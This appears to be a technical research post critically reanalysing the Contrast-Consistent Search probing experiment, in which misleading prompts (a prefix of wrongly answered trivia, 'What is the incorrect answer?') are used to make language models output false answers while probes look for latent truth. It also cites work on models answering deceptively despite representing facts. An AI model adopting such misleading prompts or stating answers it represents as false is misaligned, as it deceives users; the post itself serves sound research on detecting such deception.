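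Random labels are right half the time in a two-way task, so Min and colleagues also tried demonstrations in which every label was wrong. GPT-J's classification performance fell by nearly 10%, but it was still better than with no demonstrations. UnifiedQA, by contrast, did worse with the prefix than without it. If UnifiedQA responds to wrong labels as GPT-J does, wrong labels alone don't seem to explain that result.

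A better candidate is everything else about the prefix. Min and colleagues distinguish four things that demonstrations provide: the pairing of inputs with labels, typical inputs, the set of possible labels, and the format. When they replaced the inputs with random sentences from another source, accuracy fell by 3 to 16 points in most of their set-ups. GPT-J, in multiple-choice tasks, even fell below its level without demonstrations. When they replaced the labels with random English words, models that score the labels directly lost 5 to 16 points. The seven trivia questions have neither the inputs nor the labels of the test tasks, and correcting their answers changes neither. This fits a control in which both versions of the prefix behave alike. (It doesn't explain why GPT-J's own answers got better with the prefix. Perhaps any text in question-and-answer form helped a model that was close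 to guessing.)

It would be wrong to conclude from this that models ignore false labels. Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, object that averages over many datasets hide large effects. On one hate speech dataset, they found a difference in GPT-J's accuracy of up to 80% between entirely correct and entirely wrong labels. To measure the effect more systematically, they fitted a straight line to accuracy $y$ against the percentage $s$ of correct labels:

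$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

Over 17 classification datasets, the slope $\beta_1$ averaged 0.309 in the paper's own set-up, so performance would fall by about 31 points if the labels went from all correct to all wrong. The slope ranged from slightly negative on some datasets to 0.815 on the hate speech dataset. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) similarly reports that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels on tasks where they could beat guessing with normal labels.

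Kim and colleagues found that the slope was small mainly on tasks the models could barely do, and that calibrating the outputs made it smaller. In the prefix experiment, an effect of false answers would therefore be hard to see in the calibrated outputs of GPT-J and T5, which were close to guessing even without the prefix. Such an effect should be easier to see in UnifiedQA.

### Correct and permuted labels from the same task

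In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) effectively ran the missing experiment, though without UnifiedQA or CCS. Steinhardt is also an author of the original CCS paper. The study started from the same conjecture, that a model given a harmful context "knows" the right answer but imitates the wrong one.

They used demonstrations from the test task itself. In one condition, all the labels were correct. In the other, they permuted the classes, so that every sports article in a prompt might be labeled "business" and every business article "science". They tested 11 models on 14 text classification datasets, sampled 1,000 prompts for each combination of model and dataset, and varied the number of demonstrations from 0 to 40 (20 for GPT2-XL, which can't process such long prompts). Like Burns and colleagues, they calibrated the outputs.

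The gap between the two conditions tended to grow with the number of demonstrations. With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower with permuted labels than with correct ones, 15 points lower with random labels, and 12 points lower with half-correct labels.

Halawi and colleagues used the nine datasets with more than two classes to separate imitation from confusion. A confused model should spread its errors over all the wrong labels, while a model imitating the demonstrations should favour the wrong label that the permutation assigns. GPT-J chose that label about twice as often with 40 permuted demonstrations as with none. This test isn't possible in the CCS experiment because its two-way questions have only one wrong label.

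Halawi and colleagues then looked for where in the model the wrong answer appears. They applied the model's final output step to the hidden states of earlier layers (the logit lens), which gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. Accuracy with correct and with permuted labels was similar in the early layers, then diverged at what they call a critical layer, which for GPT-J came between layers 13 and 14 on almost every dataset. After that, accuracy tended to rise with correct labels and fall with permuted ones. Stopping early therefore helps when the demonstrations are false. The next table gives average accuracy in percent for the full model and for a version with the late layers switched off.

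| Model | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, late layers off | Permuted labels, full model | Permuted labels, late layers off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 54.2 | 53.7 | 42.0 | 44.6 |
| GPT-J | 65.5 | 64.0 | 37.4 | 47.7 |
| GPT-NeoX | 61.7 | 62.2 | 45.2 | 46.1 |

With its late layers switched off, GPT-J gains 10.3 points with permuted labels and loses only 1.5 with correct ones. This is close to what we would expect if the model had a better answer midway and then overwrote it. The gains for GPT2-XL and GPT-NeoX are small next to standard errors of about 1.5 points, although Halawi and colleagues report that stopping early helped in all 11 models and, for Llama-2-7B, on all 14 datasets. Even in GPT-J, the early answers are 16 points worse with permuted labels than with correct ones. Either the false demonstrations had already made the answers somewhat worse by then, or the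 switched-off layers start slightly too late to avoid the effect.

Halawi and colleagues also traced part of the effect to specific attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information from one token to another. Some late heads in GPT-J attend to the labels of earlier examples of the same class and make those labels more likely. Switching off the five heads that did this most on a toy dataset shrank the gap between correct and permuted labels by an average of 38.9% over the 14 real datasets, while switching off five random heads did very little. This is much better evidence of copying than a list of likely tokens is.

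The design works because the two prompts have the same kind of inputs, the same labels, the same format and about the same length, and differ only in which label goes with which input. Unfamiliar text therefore can't explain the difference in results. The CCS experiment instead compares the seven-question prefix with no prefix. Those two conditions differ in length, topic, format, kind of answer and oddity, as well as in truth, and any of these could have caused the fall in accuracy. The corrected prefix would have been the matched comparison, but it has no published numbers.

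Permuted labels might not be meaningfully false, because a model could treat them as a new code in which "positive" means bad. Halawi and colleagues tested this by replacing "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in a sentiment dataset and permuting those. If the model were only learning a code, the early layers should behave the same way in both cases. Instead, stopping early gave better-than-random accuracy with the real words but not with the letters. The early layers apparently reflect the words' ordinary meanings, which the later layers override.

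Both studies tested GPT-J. Its accuracy was far lower with false demonstrations from the same task than with true ones, but the misleading prefix of seven trivia questions did not lower it at all. So GPT-J can imitate false answers, and the prefix was a poor way to elicit them.

### False examples in newer models

Later work mostly confirms that false context can mislead models if there is enough of it and it matches the question closely enough. Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, found the same late fall in accuracy when they gave Llama 2 and Llama 3 models incorrect demonstrations. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports that four or five worked examples with false answers made little difference to accuracy, but that accuracy fell by nearly half with 40 flawed examples. Seven is much closer to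 the number that made little difference.

A wrong answer to the question being asked has a stronger effect. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 43 spatial reasoning problems. Accuracy fell by an average of 39% when the user suggested a wrong answer, and by 37% when the chat history contained wrong answers attributed to the model. They also tested seven smaller open-weight models on difficult four-option science questions, after repeating a randomly chosen wrong option ten times. The models were clearly copying, since that option made up between 75% and 99% of their errors, compared with the third or so expected if the errors were random. A model's accuracy on a question without the wrong answer also did little to predict its accuracy with it, so being able to solve a problem gave little protection.

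Correct context can also mislead a model, which is one reason the corrected prefix matters as a control. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes reasoning models that copy steps, and sometimes conclusions, from a correct worked example because it superficially resembles the new problem.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separate the effect of false text from the effect of extra text about as cleanly as Halawi and colleagues do. They had models keep a running total over many turns, adding a number from a given list each time. The researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, varied how many of these were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The amount of text before that turn stayed the same, and an answer counted as correct if it properly updated the previous total, so an earlier error didn't by itself make a new answer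 wrong. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, even in very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, which were almost perfect with an error-free history.

Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer were the exception, since their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the written reasoning did not refer back to those answers, and they suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models less inclined to continue whatever is in the context. If that holds more widely, even a well-matched prefix of false answers may not make such models' outputs diverge from their hidden states, and researchers will need another way to make the outputs wrong.

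## How normalization, retraining and scoring affect the probe's result

UnifiedQA's answers were worse with the misleading prefix, but CCS accuracy hardly changed. It was 82.1% without the prefix and 83.8% with it. CCS normalizes the hidden states, very probably trains a new probe for the prefixed text, and scores that probe under whichever orientation gives the higher accuracy. Each of these steps can hide a change in the hidden states, so the stable accuracy doesn't establish that the prefix left the model's internal representation of the answers intact, though that is the natural explanation.

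### What normalization removes

Suppose the prefix adds the same vector $c$ to every hidden state and also stretches every state by the same factor $s > 0$. The mean of each half of the contrast pairs then changes in exactly the same way, from $\mu^\pm$ to $s\mu^\pm + c$. Subtracting the new mean gives

$$\left(s\,\phi(x^\pm) + c\right) - \left(s\,\mu^\pm + c\right) = s\left(\phi(x^\pm) - \mu^\pm\right)$$

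The vector $c$ is gone, however large it was. Dividing by the typical length of these centred vectors removes $s$ as well, so CCS would train on the same numbers as before and its accuracy could not change. Burns and colleagues compute separate means for the two halves and for each wording, so $c$ could even differ between them and still vanish. (Their revised paper divides by the average length of the hidden states before centring, which $c$ does affect. That leaves a common change of scale, which a retrained probe can offset with larger or smaller weights.)

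This matters because $c$ could be something we want to know about. For example, true texts might sit at +1 along some direction and false ones at −1. After seven absurd answers, the model might treat everything that follows as less credible and shift every text by −2. True texts would then sit at −1, where the false ones used to be, and false texts at −3. Since half the texts are true, the mean would move from 0 to −2, and subtracting it would restore +1 and −1. CCS's accuracy would stay the same even though the model now represented every answer as false.

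A shift common to both halves of a contrast pair would cancel even without normalization, because the CCS prediction depends only on which half scores higher. (Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog defines a probe's truth score as the difference between the two halves' scores.) Normalization is needed for shifts that differ between the halves. The final word causes the largest of these, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) calls it the most salient feature of the differences within contrast pairs.

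The model's own answers get similar protection from calibration. For labels of one token each, the gap between the two scores is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final hidden state $h$:

$$l_+ - l_- = (w_+ - w_-)^\top h$$

Adding $c$ to every $h$ changes every gap by the same amount, $(w_+ - w_-)^\top c$, and the threshold $\gamma$ moves by that amount too, so accuracy doesn't fall. Stretching every gap by the same factor doesn't lower accuracy either, because the order of the questions stays the same. UnifiedQA's drop of 9.5 points must therefore come from an effect on the outputs that varies between questions. Normalization would not protect CCS from such an effect, since subtracting a mean removes only the part that all questions share. CCS's stable accuracy thus shows that, in the encoder states the probe used, any varying effect was either too weak to blur the difference between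 right and wrong answers or in a direction that didn't blur it.

### Retraining on prefixed text

Burns and colleagues do not say whether they trained new probes for the prefix condition, but they very probably did. They add the prefix to each prompt before computing the hidden states, and they say the setting is otherwise the same as in their main results, where each probe is trained and tested on questions from one dataset. The released code also suggests that they trained new probes. According to *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, which lists the code's faults, it normalizes the hidden states before splitting them into training and test sets. Both sets would then normally come from the same batch of prompts, either all with the prefix or all without it. The supervised ceiling also rose by 1.7 points in T5 and 1.0 in GPT-J, which would be odd for a probe fitted to text without the prefix.

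A retrained probe tests whether the prefixed hidden states still contain the information in a form that some linear probe can use. A probe trained on clean text and then tested on prefixed text would show whether the information is still in the same place. These can come apart. Suppose the prefix applies the same invertible linear map $A$ to all the normalized hidden states, for example a rotation. A new probe with weights $\theta' = (A^{-1})^\top\theta$ then gives exactly the old outputs:

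$$\theta'^\top A\,\tilde\phi = \theta^\top A^{-1} A\,\tilde\phi = \theta^\top\tilde\phi$$

Training may not find these particular weights, but nothing in the hidden states prevents it. The old probe, with weights $\theta$, could fail completely.

UnifiedQA's output layer resembles the old probe because its weights stay fixed when the prefix is added. The original comparison therefore favours CCS for a reason that has little to do with truth. The researchers could fit a new probe to the altered hidden states, while the model processed them with its existing weights. The next table compares how the change affects each, assuming that it also reaches the states that the output layer uses.

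| Effect of the prefix on the hidden states | Retrained probe | Probe trained on clean text | Calibrated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the same vector to every state | No change | No change | No change |
| Moves the information to a new direction | Little change | Falls | Falls |
| Blurs right and wrong answers together | Falls | Falls | Falls |

The published UnifiedQA results are equally consistent with the second row and with an encoding that the prefix did not change. If the second row is right, the information about the answers was still present, but the model's later computation may not have been able to use it. The model would then have "known" the answers in a weaker sense than most people would take from the result.

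Some evidence suggests that a probe trained on clean text would have done well anyway. Burns and colleagues trained and tested CCS on every pair of datasets, and probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across datasets, compared with 71.2% for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. A direction that survives a change of task and answer words may well survive seven odd questions. They normalized each dataset separately in this test, though, and they give no result for a transfer from clean to prefixed text. (A follow-up in 2023 did train its probes on clean text.)

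Logistic regression, the supervised ceiling, reached 89.8% accuracy without the prefix and 90.1% with it, which is the best evidence that UnifiedQA's hidden states kept the information. The difference is smaller than the standard error of about half a point at this accuracy, and logistic regression doesn't depend on CCS finding a good direction. But it too was presumably refitted on prefixed text, so it shows that the information stayed linearly readable, not that it stayed in the same direction.

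The ceiling also has an easier task than CCS. The regression gets both halves of a pair as separate inputs, so on film reviews it could succeed by detecting that a review is favourable, a feature that both halves may contain, without any sign that the model had compared the review with the proposed answer. CCS can't do this, because whatever the two halves share cancels out of its prediction. A regression trained on the difference between the halves would have been a better ceiling for this purpose.

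Retraining also adds chance variation. Schouten and Bloem trained CCS on Llama-2-7b from 30 random starting points for each of nine datasets. At the answer token, accuracy hardly varied on IMDB and Amazon, but its standard deviation was 6 points on COPA and RTE. If five of the ten datasets in the original experiment varied that much and the rest not at all, the standard deviation would be about 1.3 points for the average and about 1.9 for the difference between two conditions. This variation alone could produce the 1.7-point gain for CCS in UnifiedQA.

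This is probably too pessimistic for UnifiedQA. Burns and colleagues kept the run with the lowest loss out of ten, and Roger found that different starting points led to roughly the same direction on datasets where a supervised probe reaches at least 90% accuracy. But Roger also found more than 20 mutually perpendicular directions that classify almost as well as the first one. A probe trained with the prefix and one trained without it may therefore use different features even if their accuracy is nearly equal.

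### Scoring the better orientation

CCS is scored in whichever orientation gives the higher accuracy, so a probe that is right on 30% of items scores 70%. The model's own answers are scored as given, so if they are right on 30% of items, they score 30%. This difference in scoring has no effect when the misleading prefix does little harm, but it has a large effect when the prefix pushes accuracy well below 50%.

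If a prefix reversed the encoding on every item, so that right answers were encoded the way wrong ones had been, a probe that was right on 82.1% of items would now be right on 17.9%. The experimenter would then swap the two groups and report 82.1%. If the model's own answers followed the reversed encoding, their accuracy would fall from 80.4% to 19.6%. The results would look like strong evidence that the model knows the truth and says the opposite, even though its hidden states had changed along with its answers.

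More generally, if the prefix reverses a random share $q$ of the items and the original accuracy is $a$, the reported CCS accuracy in percent is

$$50 + |1 - 2q|\,(a - 50)$$

The model's own answers follow the same formula without the absolute value signs.

| Share of items reversed | Probe's accuracy before choosing the orientation | Reported CCS accuracy | Accuracy of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
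| 0% | 82.1 | 82.1 | 80.4 |
| 16% | 71.8 | 71.8 | 70.7 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 84% | 28.2 | 71.8 | 29.3 |
| 100% | 17.9 | 82.1 | 19.6 |

Reversing the encodings of 16% of items would produce almost exactly the drop in UnifiedQA's accuracy, but it would also lower CCS's accuracy to about 72%, and CCS's accuracy didn't fall. The scoring rule could hide only a nearly complete reversal, which is unlikely because UnifiedQA still answered 70.9% of items correctly. To do that, its decoder would have had to turn most of the reversed encodings back into right answers. The scoring rule can't exclude this, but there is no reason to believe it happened.

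A reversal confined to one or two datasets is harder to rule out. It would not lower CCS's accuracy, because the orientation can differ from one test set to the next. Reversing the outputs on a whole dataset would lower zero-shot accuracy there by about 61 points, and the ten-dataset average by about 6, so one or two such datasets would account for the entire 9.5-point drop. The reversal would have to affect whole datasets, because if the prefix had reversed a sixth of the wordings within each dataset, the standard deviation of accuracy across wordings would have been more than 20 points, and the published figure is 7.8. Burns and colleagues would very likely have mentioned a dataset on which UnifiedQA reliably gave the wrong label, since they were hoping for that kind of imitation. Results for each dataset under a fixed orientation would rule out such a reversal, but the published averages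 don't.

Accuracy also doesn't depend on how far apart the two halves score. Roger found that CCS probes sometimes had a higher test loss than a constant output of 0.4 would, because they often rated both answers as true or both as false, yet they still classified accurately. The prefix could therefore have made UnifiedQA's encoding much less consistent without changing the probe's accuracy. The test loss in the two conditions would show whether this happened, but Burns and colleagues don't report it.

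Later measures of consistency don't determine the probe's orientation either. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) applies CCS to pairs of harmful and safe statements and notes that a model can separate the two well while favoring the harmful ones. It adds two metrics. One of them, the Contradiction Index, is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. The metrics can detect an incoherent encoding, but neither changes if the harmful and safe statements are swapped, so they can't detect an encoding that is coherent but reversed.

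### Finding the orientation with conjunctions

Burns and colleagues propose a label-free method that could detect whether the probe's true and false groups are swapped. Joining two statements from different groups with "and" should produce a statement that lands in the false group. Using "or" instead should produce one that lands in the true group, which gives a second check.

Suppose a true statement T and a false statement F are in different groups, and the prefix has reversed their positions. The model might still distinguish true from false correctly but encode the distinction with the opposite sign. "T and F" is then false and falls in F's group, so the method labels the groups correctly and the probe scores 82.1%. Alternatively, the model might now treat wrong answers as right ones. It would then process T as false and F as true, so "T and F" would count as false and fall in T's group.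 The method would label that group as false, and the probe would score 17.9%. Reporting the better orientation gives 82.1% in both cases, although the model still has the right answer only in the first.

Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised. How well this works must depend on how reliably a probe classifies conjunctions, which *CCS on Compound Sentences* tested using answers to TruthfulQA questions. Probes trained on single answers scored about 75% on conjunctions in both Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, but only 64% and 61% on disjunctions. Untrained random probes scored 55% to 58% on the same compound statements. The post suggests that probes did worse on disjunctions because "or" can mean "one or both" or "exactly one".

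An accuracy of 75% on conjunctions might be enough to choose the probe's orientation, since this is a single choice and an experimenter can take a majority vote over hundreds of conjunctions. But random probes should average 50% unless someone picks their orientation, so the post's accuracies are probably also for the better orientation. If that orientation was chosen separately for conjunctions, the 75% shows that the probe can separate true conjunctions from false ones, but it doesn't show that the false ones land on the probe's false side.

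Using a few labels is an easier fix. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025), a software package with an improved version of CCS, avoids the ambiguity with Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an offset to a classifier's scores and usually requires labelled examples. For the prefix experiment, the researchers could use labels from the regular condition to train and orient a probe on clean text, then keep its weights and orientation for the prefixed text. A full reversal would then appear as an accuracy of about 18%.

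### Faults in the released code

Burns and colleagues released their code as a GitHub repository and a zip file, and Roger warns that both "contain major bugs". Roger says the paper's experiments used the code in the zip file, so its bugs matter more here. The repository's linear probe, for instance, lacks the sigmoid function, which would be a serious problem for anyone who reuses it but presumably didn't affect the published numbers.

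*Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS* lists few faults in the zip file that could change a result. The most important is that the code appended a space and an end-of-sequence token to the text for GPT-J, when it should have appended nothing. CCS uses the hidden state of the last token, and Roger found that adding some phrases after the answer made CCS much less accurate on GPT-J's last layer. GPT-J's CCS scores of 61.7% and 61.2% may therefore be too low. Added phrases made no difference in UnifiedQA, and the list includes no such fault for that model.

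The code normalizes the data before splitting it, so the test questions help determine the means. This uses no labels and applies to both conditions, so it can hardly explain why CCS stayed accurate when the outputs did not. The code also rescales hidden states by the length of the vectors, a step described in the 2024 revision but not in the original paper. That would explain why the CCS figures are the same in both versions.

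The list does not mention the misleading prefix. Roger also reran CCS on UnifiedQA without the prefix, using a corrected version of the zip file. A single probe trained on all the datasets the model handles well reached 92%, so the bugs do not explain the high accuracy in the regular condition. Roger did not rerun the prefix condition, so there is no similar check on the 83.8%.

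## Encoder and decoder states give different results in UnifiedQA

The 83.8% comes from UnifiedQA's encoder, whereas the model's own answers come from its decoder. When Burns and colleagues ran CCS on the decoder's hidden states instead, the misleading prefix lowered its accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a fall as in the model's own answers. The claim that UnifiedQA internally represented one answer and gave another assumes that the probe and the output reflect the same computation, which isn't true of the published result.

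### Three ways of running the model

In an encoder-decoder model such as UnifiedQA, the decoder produces the answer one token at a time, using the encoder's hidden states and the tokens it has already produced. The decoder does not affect the encoder's hidden states.

The two kinds of probe and the model's own answer each require a different run.

| Measurement | Text for the encoder | Text for the decoder | Accuracy without → with the prefix |
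|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer | Question | Each label, to be scored as output | 80.4 → 70.9 (−9.5) |
| CCS on decoder states | Question | Proposed answer | 81.0 → 73.5 (−7.5) |
| CCS on encoder states | Question and proposed answer | Nothing | 82.1 → 83.8 (+1.7) |

In the prefix condition, the encoder's text starts with the seven questions in all three runs. The reported CCS result uses encoder states, so it comes from a run in which UnifiedQA generates no answer. When UnifiedQA generates an answer, the encoder's text contains no proposed answer, although many wordings list both options in the question. Recognizing a right answer and producing one are different tasks, and odd text may well disrupt one more than the other.

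The decoder probe is much closer to the model's own answer. The encoder gets the same text in both runs, so any damage the prefix does there affects both measurements. The two measurements still use different decoder states. When the label is one token, the model scores it from the state just before it, while the probe uses the state after it.

The two probes use different parts of the model, and the encoder processes different text in each case. The 7.5-point fall could therefore come from the decoder's layers or from the encoder doing worse with the prefix when it has only the question.

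### What the headline would have been

Burns and colleagues chose the encoder states over the decoder states by comparing their unsupervised loss rather than their accuracy, and they report the decoder figures in the main text. But they don't give the losses or say whether they compared them with the prefix, without it, or both. The choice matters little without the prefix, where the two accuracies differ by 1.1 points, but the difference grows to 10.3 points with it.

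If the decoder's loss had been lower than the encoder's, the main finding would have been that the prefix lowered accuracy by 9.5 points for the outputs and 7.5 for CCS. CCS's lead over the outputs would have grown from 0.6 points to 2.6, instead of from 1.7 to 12.9. The 2.6-point lead is only a little over two standard errors.

With UnifiedQA's decoder figures in place of its encoder figures, misleading prompts would also lower average CCS accuracy over the five models excluding T0 from 71.0% to 69.1%. This 1.9-point loss is about the same as the 1.8-point loss for the models' outputs, so CCS would no longer be more robust on average.

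The other two encoder-decoder models fit this pattern. CCS held up better than the outputs in T5, where the researchers used encoder states, but not in T0, where they used decoder states. The support is modest, because the changes are small and there are no published figures with the prefix for T5's decoder or T0's encoder.

### Hidden knowledge or an unaffected encoder

Burns and colleagues say this difference suggests that "intermediate layers are more robust and less correlated with the model outputs". They count the encoder's last layer as intermediate because the decoder comes after it. On this view, UnifiedQA represents the right answer partway through the network, but later processing keeps it from reaching the output.

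The deflationary reading is that the encoder is good at representing whether a question and an answer fit together, whatever the decoder later does. Seven odd questions don't stop it from doing this, but that reveals little about what happens when the model answers. Suppose someone replaced all the decoder's weights with random numbers. The outputs would drop to about 50%, while CCS on the encoder states would stay at exactly 83.8%. The gap of 34 points would look like a spectacular case of hidden knowledge, but the model would simply be broken. (The decoder did influence the encoder during training. It has no effect on the encoder's states afterwards.)

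Burns and colleagues themselves produced a large gap between CCS and the model's output without misleading the model. They took a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in masked words and gave it Amazon reviews with nothing masked. They put the label before the review so that the output at the last token would not be very informative about the label. Comparing the scores for "positive" and "negative" at that token gave a calibrated accuracy of 71.6%, while CCS reached 93.7%. This is good evidence that CCS can do more than recover the output. But it isn't an example of a model giving an answer that contradicts its knowledge, because the researchers deliberately chose an uninformative output.

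Experiments that the paper doesn't include could distinguish the two readings. If UnifiedQA has the right answer but the decoder fails to use it, the encoder states from the run that produces the model's answer should still contain the right one. A probe trained with labels could test this, but CCS can't, because those states are identical for both halves of a contrast pair. Accuracy should also fall in the decoder's later layers but not in its early ones. Skipping the later layers might then improve the answers, as it did for GPT-J under false demonstrations.

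The deflationary reading predicts only that the encoder probe will stay accurate under anything that harms just the decoder, whether or not it involves falsehood. A prefix of correctly answered arithmetic problems might harm just the decoder by making it more likely to output numbers. The published figures fit both readings. CCS results for the prefix with correct answers would have helped distinguish them, since a similar gap between encoder and decoder could not then come from imitating wrong answers.

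*DecoderLens* (2023) describes a method that could help locate the damage by giving the decoder the states of an earlier encoder layer instead of the last one. The study tested three sizes of Flan-T5, another fine-tuned version of T5, on the capitals of all 193 members of the United Nations. With capitalized prompts, all three did better when the decoder used an intermediate encoder layer than when it used the last one. If UnifiedQA's answers to prefixed questions also improved this way, part of the damage would lie in the encoder when the model is answering, even though the encoder probe showed none when the text included a proposed answer.

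A more direct test is to change the feature that a probe finds and see whether the output changes. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) did this with Llama-3-8B, which has no separate encoder. The model completed statements about which language someone speaks, after a series of true or false sentences. A linear classifier separated true statements from false ones with over 95% accuracy in all middle and late layers. Intervening on the hidden states in the subspace that encodes truth tended to raise the probability of the correct word, even after false sentences. The encoding of truth therefore seems to affect the output in this model.

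Nobody has shown this for the UnifiedQA result, and the same intervention would be awkward there. The encoder probe's direction separates right proposed answers from wrong ones, but when UnifiedQA answers a question, the encoder's input contains no proposed answer whose representation could be moved along that direction.

### Distracting text after the answer

Roger found a similar difference between layers without using false answers to mislead the model. In the original experiments, the text nearly always ends with the proposed answer, but a probe that detects whether a statement is true should still work if a few words follow the statement. Roger therefore added a full stop, the confirmation "That's right!" or the request "Mark for this question:", and ran CCS on two layers. Roger tested only datasets that the model handles well, with ten random seeds each.

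The suffixes made no difference in UnifiedQA's encoder, either at the last layer or eight layers earlier, and accuracy was highest at the last layer. In GPT-J, the full stop was harmless, but both phrases made CCS much less accurate at the last of its 28 layers. They reduced accuracy less eight layers earlier. The two GPT-J layers gave about the same accuracy without a suffix or with only a full stop.

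Roger offers an explanation and labels it speculative. UnifiedQA's encoder builds abstract features for the decoder to use, so information about truth should be most available at the end of the encoder. GPT-J builds such features too, but the same stack of layers also has to predict the next token. By the last layer, GPT-J may have lost features that don't help with that prediction.

This explanation would also apply to UnifiedQA's decoder, since it predicts tokens too. After a proposed answer such as "positive", the output will most likely end, and whether "positive" was correct may matter little for predicting that. A probe at that point could be fragile even if the decoder had used the right information to choose its answer one step earlier.

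Burns replied in a comment on Roger's post that the result felt similar to the finding that intermediate layers do better than later ones with a misleading prompt. The resemblance seems real, but it favours the deflationary reading. The text "Mark for this question:" contains no wrong answer for the model to imitate, yet it still makes the last layer worse for CCS than an earlier one. The same pattern in UnifiedQA is therefore weak evidence of a conflict between what a model represents as true and what it outputs. The GPT-J comparison is also cleaner in one respect, because both layers come from the same run on the same text.

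The suffixes did not harm logistic regression on GPT-J's last layer, so the information was still there, but CCS failed to find it. Roger couldn't explain why. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a related failure in supervised probes. A probe fitted only in contexts where the truth matches the prescribed answer cannot distinguish the two, and it can fail when they differ. A probe fitted on mixed contexts, with more labelled examples, separated true from false perfectly in the final layer of the main model tested.

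The fall to 73.5% in UnifiedQA's decoder may likewise be a failure of CCS and not a loss of information. The published supervised ceiling of 90.1% with the prefix is for encoder states, so it doesn't show whether the decoder states lost information. If a supervised probe on the decoder states with the prefix also reached about 90%, the right answers would be recoverable from the decoder too, and the difference between the encoder and decoder results would mostly be due to CCS.

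### Accuracy across the layers

Burns and colleagues also ran CCS and logistic regression on every second layer of all six models, including encoders and decoders, and plotted the results averaged over the datasets. In T5 and UnifiedQA, CCS did better in the middle of the network than at the end. Roger notes from the same plots that the middle was only very slightly better in GPT-J.

The researchers argue that if CCS merely recovered what the outputs contain, it should work best right before the output. This is reasonable, and together with the DeBERTa test it makes it unlikely that the probe simply copies the output. But CCS can work well on a layer even if the model doesn't use what the probe finds there.

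The layer-by-layer plots also don't appear to cover the misleading prefix. The only published comparison with the prefix is between the last layers of UnifiedQA's encoder and decoder, so it doesn't show where accuracy falls. Accuracy may decline gradually through the decoder, drop suddenly at some layer, or already be low at the decoder's first layer. A late drop would support the idea that the decoder overrides a right answer, while an early one would suggest that the decoder never represented that answer in a form CCS could find.

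Later work on deception has met the same difficulty. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to predict whether the model would output "True" or "False". The probes worked well under all three kinds of instruction tested, including deceptive ones, with accuracy peaking around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. The paper suggests that the models retain the facts and that a late change in token selection produces the false answer, though it acknowledges that probes can't prove this. The result seems to be at least as strong evidence against a late change, because if probes can already predict the false answer from the middle layers, the model probably chooses it before the last few layers.

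## Later tests with prompts that mislead more strongly

Even with the misleading prefix, UnifiedQA answered seven in ten questions correctly, and most other models' answers barely changed. *Robustness of Contrast-Consistent Search to Adversarial Prompting* (Nandi and colleagues, 2023), a project from the mentored research programme AI Safety Hub Labs, extended the experiment with prompts intended to mislead models more strongly. One prompt made UnifiedQA answer almost three in four questions incorrectly but barely changed the accuracy of CCS. In DeBERTa, however, another prompt made both the model's answers and the CCS probes inaccurate.

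### Four prompts and a probe trained on clean text

The study used the original datasets and five of the six original models, leaving out T0. Each of its four prompts added one sentence to the ordinary question.

| Prompt | Added sentence | Models whose answers it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Prefix | "What is the incorrect answer?", before the question | UnifiedQA, T5 |
| Ask Suffix | The same sentence, after the question | UnifiedQA, RoBERTa, DeBERTa |
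| Incorrect Prefix | "One of the following choices is", then the wrong answer | All four |
| Correct Prefix | "One of the following choices is", then the right answer | All four |

The last column leaves out GPT-J. Its own answers were right only 52.4% of the time on clean text and hardly changed with any of the prompts, so Nandi and colleagues excluded it from their analysis.

They trained each CCS probe on clean text and tested it on the altered text, so the probe could not adapt to the misleading prompts, as the original probes very probably could. This matters most for the Incorrect Prefix, which always names the wrong answer. A probe trained on the altered text could get every question right just by checking whether the proposed answer repeats the one named in the prefix.

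For comparison, the researchers trained a supervised probe on clean text with the correct labels, and averaged the results of 100 random probes. They calibrated the models' own answers as in the original experiment. They do not say whether they centred the altered hidden states on their own mean or on the mean of the clean ones. If they used the altered states' own mean, normalization would still have removed any shift that the added sentence caused equally in every hidden state.

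### UnifiedQA's answers and the probe's

The Ask Prefix had the largest effect on UnifiedQA. The accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 85% to 27%, while CCS accuracy went from 81% to 80%. Distraction or noise could only have pushed the model's accuracy towards 50%. To lose 58 points, the model must have switched from the right answer to the wrong one on at least 58% of questions, so this prompt misled the model as Burns and colleagues had hoped their prefix would.

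Nandi and colleagues also report how often the probe and the output disagreed. The rate was 24% on clean text and 70% with the Ask Prefix. The probe was right in 51% of the disagreements on clean text and in 86% of them with the prompt. These figures can be checked against the accuracies. When two methods disagree on a two-way question, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree on a share $D$ of the questions and CCS is right in a share $P$ of those, then

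$$\text{CCS accuracy} - \text{output accuracy} = D\,(2P - 1)$$

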